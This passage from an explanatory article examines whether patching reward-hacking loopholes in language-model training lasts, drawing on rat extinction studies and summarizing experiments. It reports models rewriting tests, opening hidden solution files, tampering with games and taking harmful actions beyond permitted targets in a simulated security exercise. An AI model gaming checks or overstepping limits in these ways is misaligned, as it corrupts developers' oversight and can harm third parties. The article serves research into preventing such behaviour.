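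The loophole stayed open throughout these experiments, so they show what drives a model back to hacking, not what survives a patch. They also differ from resurgence because the rats had been rewarded for pressing the old lever for 25 sessions, whereas the models' early rewrites almost never earned a reward. The models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, so what returned was mostly an inclination they already had, now with a method that worked. A patched model might therefore hack when honest work fails, even if training had removed everything it learned about the hack. Showing how much its history contributed would require a control model that faced the same failures without that training.

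### Reducing what a hack earns

Reducing the reward for hacks can also shift the balance between hacking and honest work, and Wu and Tang designed a training penalty to do this. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding. One sentence in each pair expressed the intention to take an illegitimate shortcut, and the other did not. They then calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two sentences, using 60 of the pairs. An answer's shortcut score measures how far the model's activity for that answer points in the direction of this difference. The score separated hacks from other answers very well. Similar scores for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked hacking much less closely.

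During training, answers with an above-average shortcut score for their group lost some of their reward. If z is the number of standard deviations above the average, the two versions of the penalty turned a reward r into

- r − 2z (subtraction)
- r(1 − 2σ(z)) (multiplication)

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at z = 0 toward 1. Take a successful hack that earns 3.5 points and has a z of 1. Subtraction leaves it with 1.5 points, still more than the 0.5 for an honest answer that compiles but fails the tests. Multiplication leaves it with about −1.6, so it is worse than an honest failure.

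The hacking rates below come from tests with write access, and the shares of problems solved come from tests without it.

| Training | Phi-4-mini, hacking | Phi-4-mini, solved | Llama-3.2-3B, hacking | Llama-3.2-3B, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests locked from the start, no penalty | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Tests writable, no penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Writable, subtraction | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
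| Writable, penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Writable, multiplication | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

Measured against models trained on locked tests, multiplication prevented 77% of the excess hacking in Phi-4-mini and 83% in Llama-3.2-3B. It also preserved most of their honest ability, which nearly disappeared in the models that hacked freely. That ability matters for any later repair, because a model that can no longer solve the problems can earn little honest reward once the tests are locked. But Wu and Tang applied the penalty from the start of training, not to a model that already hacked, so it was a form of prevention, like the other penalties in this field.

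### Failure within a single task

A model can also start hacking partway through a task, without any change to its weights. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built text games with planted exploits, such as a hidden file containing the solution. Because they planted the exploits themselves, they can detect each use with ordinary software instead of a second model acting as judge.

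In one experiment, models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier games. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 such series. They often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they first opened the solution file. After opening it once, a model almost always opened it again. Two other models never hacked in this setup.

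Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", which is probably too strong. After the first hack, the model knows where to find the file, and the series with an early hack may be those in which the model was already more inclined to cheat. Either way, a single exploit that the developers overlooked could affect everything the model does afterwards in a long task. Unlike a habit learned in training, the effect should disappear when the model starts again without the memory.

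Harder games led to more hacking in most of the models and games tested. Roth and colleagues made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, and two other puzzles harder by adding disks or shuffling the pieces more. Telling a model in the prompt that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference overall, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked less. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced them in every model but did not eliminate them.

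In a preliminary study, Gerson and Aditya had three frontier models of the time, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, play tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board against a perfect opponent. The models earned 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a loss or draw. They could cheat by tampering with the game. The honest alternative was to buy a hint that gave the best next move. Gerson and Aditya varied the price of the hint and ran each model 20 times at every price.

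As the point deduction for a hint rose, the models took fewer hints and cheated more, roughly linearly. With an 11-point deduction, a win with one hint is worth −1, the same as a loss, and the models almost never took one. The same pattern appeared in chess. Three weaker models, o3-mini and two sizes of GPT-OSS, often took hints even at 11 points, so their choices didn't follow the payoffs in this way.

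The stronger models can't have been maximizing points alone, because they gave up points for hints when they could have cheated without losing any. Something evidently held them back from cheating unless a hint took away too many points. Gerson and Aditya don't know what it was, and suggest an implicit bias against cheating as one possibility. When they removed the hint option, each model cheated either almost never or almost always. A test that offers only cheating or losing can therefore hide a moderate reluctance to cheat, which a patch and further training might have strengthened or weakened.

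GPT-5 and o3 also cheated more after losing a practice game than after winning one. When they only read the result in a prompt, the effect was weaker in GPT-5 and mostly disappeared in o3. In some runs, o3 tried to read its opponent's source code and got only an error message. Gerson and Aditya restarted these runs repeatedly from just before and just after the attempt. They found that o3 was more likely to cheat when restarted after the attempt, although the error message contained no useful information. GPT-5 showed no such effect, and the o3 result comes from only four runs. If that result holds more widely, an exploit that fails because of a patch could lead some models to look for another one in the same task, even while training gradually discourages such attempts.

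### Patches that leave a task unsolvable

A patch can close a loophole that was the only realistic way to pass. The task may depend on a file that the developers deleted along with the leaked answers, or its tests may check for details found only in the reference solution. The patched environment then still encourages cheating, because a failed hack earns no less than an honest answer, and any new exploit becomes the only source of reward.

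Something close to this happened in the Avalon-M1 training, when the model fetched fixes from GitHub that it could no longer find in the Git history. Those tasks may well have been solvable, but the model earned almost no reward in sessions where it did not fetch a fix.

Anthropic reports from its own experience that flawed training environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior, particularly those that allow cheating and those that can't be solved without it. It gives no separate figures for the two kinds, so it is unclear how much the second contributes. It also asks outside evaluators to confirm before testing that every challenge is solvable in principle, because agents often look for other ways to finish when a target is offline or a task can't be completed.

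A repaired training environment should be judged by how often the model being trained can succeed honestly with the loophole closed, because a task can be solvable in principle and still be too hard for that model. The LeetCode problems that Phi-4-mini gave up on all had correct solutions, but the model could rarely find them. Developers can measure the model's honest success rate before they put the environment back into use.

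The results from rats that alternated between rewarded and unrewarded sessions suggest that some experience of honest failure could help prevent the old behavior from returning, provided the old behavior fails too. GRPO can't teach this if every failure earns the same reward, so the reward would have to distinguish between ways of failing. For example, it could give some credit to a model that reports it could not solve the task and none to one that tried to fake a solution.

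## Which ways of patching make the change last?

The three views imply different ways to make a patch. If patches mostly suppress hacking, developers should patch as many contexts as they can and make patched environments hard for the model to recognize. If further training can remove hacking, it will do so only if the model keeps attempting the hack and failing while honest work earns reward. On the prevention view, the design of the patch matters much less than having a clean checkpoint. Psychologists have long looked for ways to make extinction last, partly because people often relapse after therapy for anxiety. Some of their methods have counterparts in model training.

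### Extinction in several contexts

If a rat learns that a signal is safe only in the chamber where extinction took place, repeating extinction in other chambers might reduce its fear in new ones. Gunther, Denniston and Miller tested this in *Conducting exposure treatment in multiple contexts can prevent relapse* (1998). They taught rats to fear a signal, then put one group through extinction in three chambers and another in one. The three-chamber group showed less fear when the rats later met the signal in a new chamber. According to Paskewitz and colleagues, exposure therapy for people also works better in several contexts.

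The Rescorla-Wagner rule suggests why. In the earlier example, extinction in one new chamber lowered the tone's weight from 1 to only 0.5, because the chamber became a safety signal and protected the remaining weight from extinction. Extinction in a second new chamber lowers the weight to 0.25, and in a third to 0.125. *Learning, sleep replay and consolidation of contextual fear memories* reports a similar benefit in a neural-network model, where extinction in four contexts left less fear in a new context than the same amount of extinction in a single context.

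The procedure doesn't always work. *Extinction in multiple contexts does not necessarily make extinction less vulnerable* (Bouton, García Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2006) compared rats that had extinction in three contexts with rats that had the same number and timing of trials in one. The three-context rats showed more fear during extinction, but across three experiments, using several contexts did not reliably protect them from relapse in either new or original contexts. Chao and McConnell add that the procedure is less effective when the animal also learned the original association in several contexts. This is a concern for reward hacking because models often practice the same kind of hack in many environments, as in the Avalon-M1 training.

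In the invented example of a recognizable patch, training in one patched context lowered the hacking rate there to 0.7%, but the model still hacked half the time in the original environment, A. Suppose the developers instead train it in three different patched contexts, one after another, until the rate in each is 0.7%. This takes about 2.5 times as much training, so for comparison the table also includes a model given the same amount of training in a single context.

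| Patched training | Hacking back in A | Hacking in a new context |
|---|---|---|
| One context | 50% | 4.7% |
| One context, 2.5 times as long | 39% | 3.0% |
| Three contexts | 18% | 1.1% |

In this example, training in varied contexts helps more than extra training in the same one. But the part of the habit specific to A never changes, so the model is still most likely to hack in A. The figures also depend on the assumption that half of every change carries over to other contexts.

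### Occasional rewards during extinction

Occasional rewards during extinction can slow relearning in animals, although developers would normally want a patched exploit never to earn reward again. *The effect of gradual extinction training* (Wang, Luck and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2004 experiment by Bouton, Woods and Pineño. For eight days, rats had sessions in which food followed a signal 24 times. Over the next eight days, food followed only two of every eight signals, and it then became rarer for another four days. These rats later relearned the response more slowly than rats given ordinary extinction.

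This fits Bouton's explanation of rapid relearning, in which the first rewards after extinction cue the old behavior. The rats that got occasional rewards during extinction had learned that an unrewarded trial could follow a rewarded one, so a single reward was a weaker cue for them. Their slower relearning therefore doesn't show that they lost the original association.

Experiments with people have given mixed results. Wang and colleagues cite one with 24 people per group in which occasional shocks during extinction kept the skin response to a threatening picture from returning later but did not affect relearning. In another, 36 people stopped responding during standard extinction, but 34 who received occasional shocks did not.

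This procedure carries over badly to reinforcement learning, because GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success. In a group of sixteen answers where one hack and two honest solutions each score 3.5 points and the rest score 0.5, the hack has an advantage of +2.1. If the hack had failed, its advantage would have been −0.4, so one rewarded hack outweighs five or six failed ones. Rewarding a hack occasionally could teach a model that the hack is unreliable, but it would also make the model more likely to try it.

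### Extinction after a reminder

Some researchers have tried to change the original memory. According to *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms*, Monfils and colleagues trained rats to fear a tone, then played the tone once the next day as a reminder. They began extinction 10 minutes, one hour or six hours after the reminder. The rats that waited 10 minutes or an hour showed no spontaneous recovery, reinstatement or renewal. The proposed explanation is reconsolidation, the idea that recalling a memory makes it changeable for a few hours before the brain stores it again.

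Replications have been much less consistent. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* finds that only a minority of later studies reproduced the effect in people. In one experiment with 244 participants, fear returned whether or not they had received the reminder. Some animal experiments have failed too. *Retrieval and Reconsolidation Accounts of Fear Extinction* reports that rats given a reminder before extinction showed no sign of remembering extinction 3.25 hours later, whereas rats given ordinary extinction did. *The computational nature of memory modification* discusses an experiment in which giving mice a three-minute reminder 29 days after fear training did not make extinction more effective.

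Even where the procedure works, it may not rewrite the original memory. In *The role of prediction error and memory destabilization in extinction of cued-fear*, rats showed the effect even after receiving a drug that should have prevented that memory from becoming changeable. The paper suggests that the reminder instead strengthens what the rats learn during extinction.

A stored model has no comparable period after recall. Reminding the model of a hack before patched training could still change its behavior, but it would do so by changing the context in the prompt.

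### Gradual extinction

A more promising approach is to make the transition from training to extinction less abrupt. In *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013) gave rats three pairings of a tone with a shock. The next day, every rat heard the tone 24 times. The standard group received no shocks that day. The gradual group received shocks on trials 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the shocks became less frequent. A "gradual reverse" group received them on trials 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so they became more frequent. No rat was shocked on the last nine trials.

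One experiment tested the rats again after 30 days. Another gave them two shocks without the tone, then tested them a day later. The table shows the share of the tone's duration that the rats spent frozen in fear.

| Extinction | End of extinction, first experiment | 30 days later | End of extinction, second experiment | After the extra shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24% | 28% | 13% | 54% |
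| Gradual | 30% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
| Gradual reverse | 27% | 34% | 23% | 56% |

The benefit of gradual extinction was large after the extra shocks and fairly small after the 30-day delay. The reverse group received as many shocks during extinction as the gradual group, so the difference between them must come from the order of the shocks. But the day after extinction, the gradual group froze more than the standard group, so a developer who tested only then would have preferred the standard method. *Corrigendum* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2021) removed one rat that had no data for the 30-day test, and the main result did not change.

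Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, reduced the strength of the shocks instead of their frequency. They trained rats with a tone paired with 0.8-milliamp shocks, lowered the current to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 milliamps over three days, and then presented the tone alone. Two weeks later, these rats froze less than rats given standard extinction. In a second experiment, the difference in spontaneous recovery was not significant, but the gradual group again showed less fear after a reminder shock. Giving the weaker shocks in a scrambled order did not produce the benefit.

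The evidence from people is weaker. Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues (2015), in *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement*, tested 31 people and found a smaller startle response after gradual extinction. However, Wang and colleagues point out that the gradual group's response was already smaller at the end of extinction. They also cite three later experiments, with 107, 157 and 75 participants, that found no advantage for gradual extinction. Their own experiment, which tested 108 people on the same schedules that Gershman's group used, was inconclusive because neither group that received shocks during extinction stopped responding to the threatening picture. Some participants may have worked out the pattern of shocks.

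### Latent-cause inference

Gershman and colleagues designed their experiment to test a theory in which animals explain events by hidden situations, or latent causes, such as "tones bring shocks" or "tones are safe". According to the theory, an animal infers a new cause when events change suddenly, and what it learns about that cause leaves the old memory unchanged. If events change gradually, the animal attributes them to the old cause and revises the old memory.

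Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, turn this into a mathematical model. On each trial, the learner takes three steps:

1. It gives each known cause a prior weight, which is larger if the cause has been active often and recently. A possible new cause gets a small fixed weight.
2. It multiplies each weight by the probability that the cause would have produced the latest events, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
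3. It uses the Rescorla-Wagner rule to revise the chance of a shock that it expects from the active cause. Its expectations about other causes stay the same.

A simplified example with their settings shows why the first trials matter. After three shocks, the learner's estimated probability of a shock is 0.79 under the old cause, while the estimate for a new cause starts at 0.05. Suppose that by the next day the old cause's weight has fallen to its minimum of 0.1, and a new cause has a weight of 0.2.

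If the first tone brings no shock, the old cause scores 0.1 × 0.21 = 0.02 and the new one 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, so the learner assigns the new cause a probability of 90%. If the first tone does bring a shock, the old cause scores 0.08 and the new one 0.01, so the learner assigns the old cause a probability of 89%. That shock also raises the old cause's weight, so if the next tone brings no shock, the old cause still has a probability of about 42%, compared with 10% for a learner whose first tone brought no shock.

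Under standard extinction, the learner attributes everything it learns about safety to the new cause, so its shock expectation for the old cause stays at 0.79. After a month, the two causes are about equally likely again and the fear returns. If the learner instead attributes all 24 trials of the gradual schedule to the old cause, the same settings lower that expectation to 0.07, and the learner has no separate memory that predicts more shock.

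Song and colleagues had to modify this explanation because the original theory could not explain why the gradual and reverse schedules had different effects. Their version gives recent events more influence and assumes that animals settle on a single interpretation between sessions and tend to repeat their last behavior. It still reproduces only the ranking of the three groups, not their actual levels of fear.

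The theory predicts that an abrupt patch should leave a language model's old hacking habit intact for the old situation, while a gradual one should weaken it, but this has not been established. Abruptness may also mean something different for a model. A rat can notice that the shocks have suddenly stopped, but a language model usually doesn't see its training reward, so a change in the reward alone gives it no sign that the situation is new. It would need a visible clue, such as a missing directory or a new error message. If so, a patch that corrects the scoring and leaves the model's input unchanged should affect the old habit even if developers apply it all at once.

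Phasing out the reward for a hack also has a drawback, because the model keeps earning reward for the hack in the meantime. Experiments by Clarke and colleagues suggest that mixing bad and clean examples can tie misbehavior more closely to a cue, which is a reason to close the loophole everywhere at once. Researchers could compare the two approaches by taking two copies of a model that hacks, removing the reward suddenly for one and gradually for the other, and testing both in the original environment.

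### Leaving the loophole visible

Another choice is whether to delete an exploit or leave it in place without reward. The animal evidence favors leaving it, since rats learned little about a lever they could not press. Policy gradients give another reason to leave it, because only attempts at the hack can directly lower its probability. If a leaked solution stays visible but copying it earns nothing, the model practices working honestly in the situation that used to trigger the hack.

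Training reports rarely test the two methods separately. Zhang and colleagues, for example, deleted leaked solutions and protected the remaining test files at the same time, so we can't tell from their results which repair changed the model's propensity more. To compare the methods directly, researchers would train one model under each kind of patch, then restore the same leak for both.

A visible loophole is useful only if exploiting it earns no reward. The model may also learn to avoid one version of the exploit and find another, as happened under repeated patching in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. Loopholes found there through reinforcement learning needed about as many separate patches as those found by EvoPrompt, a method that searches for better prompts. But the reinforcement learning loopholes survived much longer as the shared list of rules grew.

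The monitor penalties and Wu and Tang's training penalty also left exploits available, but the penalties were used only for prevention. Developers could plant exploits, as Roth and colleagues did, to count how often a patched model still tries to hack.

### Recontextualization

Developers can also change the prompt between producing an answer and training on it. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) have the model answer under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, such as "be honest to the user". They score the answer as usual, then train the model as if it had answered a more permissive prompt, such as "lie to the user". The model learns to give the better answer even when the prompt allows a worse one. Inoculation prompting also uses a permissive prompt in training, but it doesn't require the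 answers to come from a less permissive one.

They tested the method in three settings:

- GPT-4.1-mini answered requests that came with easily gamed measures of quality, such as the number of keywords.
- The same model wrote Python programs for problems in which one of three visible tests was wrong.
- Llama-3.1-8B wrote emails under a reward that favored lies a detector had missed.

In all three cases, recontextualization reduced the misbehavior that ordinary training would have reinforced. A general instruction to overfit to the evaluation criteria worked better than naming the specific exploit, so developers may not have to anticipate every hack.

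The third setting is the most useful comparison with a patch. The reward model learned from examples in which an undetected lie scored 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. When the detector caught only 70% of lies, recontextualization produced more honest reward than ordinary training. When it caught 95%, ordinary training lowered the rate of deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualization lowered it only to 6.0%. This suggests that correcting the reward well works better than changing the prompt, and that recontextualization is most useful when developers can't fully repair the reward.

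Azarbal and colleagues tested the trained models under neutral prompts and under prompts that encouraged or discouraged misbehavior. The benefit persisted under all of these prompts, although hacking was still most common when the prompt encouraged it. This tested whether the behavior returns in a new context, but they report no test of whether later training brings it back. They also did not start with a model that had already learned to hack from its training reward. They warn that the method may become less effective over long training runs, and it somewhat reduced the models' ability to follow instructions.

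A note to the article proposes a version much closer to patching. The model would first solve tasks in an environment without loopholes. Developers would then add loopholes and train the model to give the same honest solutions there. This would provide examples of ignoring an exploit even if the model no longer attempts that exploit, which reinforcement learning can't easily do. The hard part is adding loopholes that look realistic and that the model would otherwise be likely to exploit.

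### Distilling the corrected model

All of these methods keep the weights that learned the hack. Distillation replaces some or all of those weights by training a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used distillation to make the removal of capabilities more durable.

Their first experiment shows that a model's outputs can reveal little about what it has retained. They trained a 100-million-parameter language model on one billion tokens of English and one billion of Korean, and a control model on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the control on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost identical. They also trained a student model with random starting weights to imitate the control in the same way.

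All three models were then trained on Korean for up to 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the control, while the new student learned it at nearly the same speed as the control. A similar experiment with multiplication and division gave the same result. Even a nearly perfect match with a never-trained control in ordinary tests therefore does not establish removal.

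In practice, developers don't have such a control to imitate. Lee and colleagues next used three standard methods to suppress the unwanted capability, then distilled each suppressed model into a fresh network. The students relearned the capability much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The results depended on the quality of the teacher. In arithmetic, distillation worked less well with a teacher that had 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to remove than with one that had 80% and 1.3%.

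Training a fresh network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights and repairing them through distillation. The damaged weights are

θ = (1 − α)θₛ + αβN,

where θₛ stands for the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise, and β sets the size of the noise. With α at 0.6, for example, each weight shrinks to 40% of its old value before the noise comes in. A larger α made relearning harder but required more training to restore the useful skills. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation.

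The result was less clear with Gemma-2-2B, a larger model that had learned hazardous knowledge in its original training. Distillation again slowed relearning, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by an average of 4.88%. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained it too little after the damage, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training did.

Distillation would have a clear advantage against reward hacking because a fresh student learns only from the outputs it receives, so it would not automatically inherit hacking habits tied to situations those outputs don't cover. In the invented example, a student trained only on the corrected model's work in the patched environment would have no direct source for the habit that belongs to A. But Lee and colleagues tested capabilities, not propensities such as reward hacking. A student could still copy any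 hacks that remain in the teacher's outputs, much as OpenAI's models picked up mentions of goblins from earlier models' answers. It could also discover the hack by itself in later training.

If the hack appeared late in training and a clean checkpoint exists, rolling back would probably be much cheaper than distillation. Distillation is more attractive when the behavior began too early in training to roll back, or when developers already plan to distill the model to reduce the cost of running it.

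### Alignment environments in Claude's training

A broader way to vary the context is to add environments that teach restraint. In its September 2026 assessment of the four security incidents, Anthropic describes taking an ordinary training environment and adding a legitimate obstacle that makes the task impossible. The model earns reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. Unlike a plain patch, such an environment rewards the model for stopping when honest work fails.

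Anthropic had early versions of a few of these environments when it trained Claude Mythos 5. It trained one version of the model with them and another without, and chose the version without them because employees found it much more usable. There was also weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers removing them a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment.

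To measure the effect of additional alignment environments, Anthropic trained a checkpoint from midway through reinforcement learning with a wider set of them. It then tested for biased reasoning, such as explaining away evidence that a target was real. A grader scored the reasoning in twelve simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10. The mean score was 5.2 at the original checkpoint, 2.8 after training with the wider set, and 4.1 in the final Mythos 5, which came from the same checkpoint.

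The scenarios were not part of training, so the improvement carried over to new situations. About half of the improvement may have had other causes, since the score also fell by 1.1 points in the final Mythos 5, which didn't have the additional environments. The two branches may also have differed in more than the environments. When Anthropic dropped the early versions, it also changed the rewards to penalize unnecessary clarifying questions, and a model that asks fewer questions might be quicker to assume that an action is allowed.

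Anthropic also recreated the most serious incident as a simulated security exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted targets. It ran each model 150 times and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%.

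The models differ in too many ways to attribute this drop to the alignment environments. Anthropic also repaired or removed flawed environments, and the mix of training tasks changed from one model to the next. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason for differences in a related test of sandbox escapes, so fixing the flawed environments may have mattered as much as adding the alignment ones. The older models Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in only 21–27% of runs, so the fall from Mythos 5 to the newer models looks more like a return from an exceptionally bad result than steady progress.

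The rates are uncertain because an automated auditor adapted the exercise to each model and tried to provoke harmful behavior. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only when they said, correctly, that the situation was simulated. Comparing the two training branches therefore gives better evidence of the environments' effect than comparing finished models. But the branch comparison tests whether better behavior carries over to new scenarios, not whether it would survive further training in an environment that rewards getting around obstacles.
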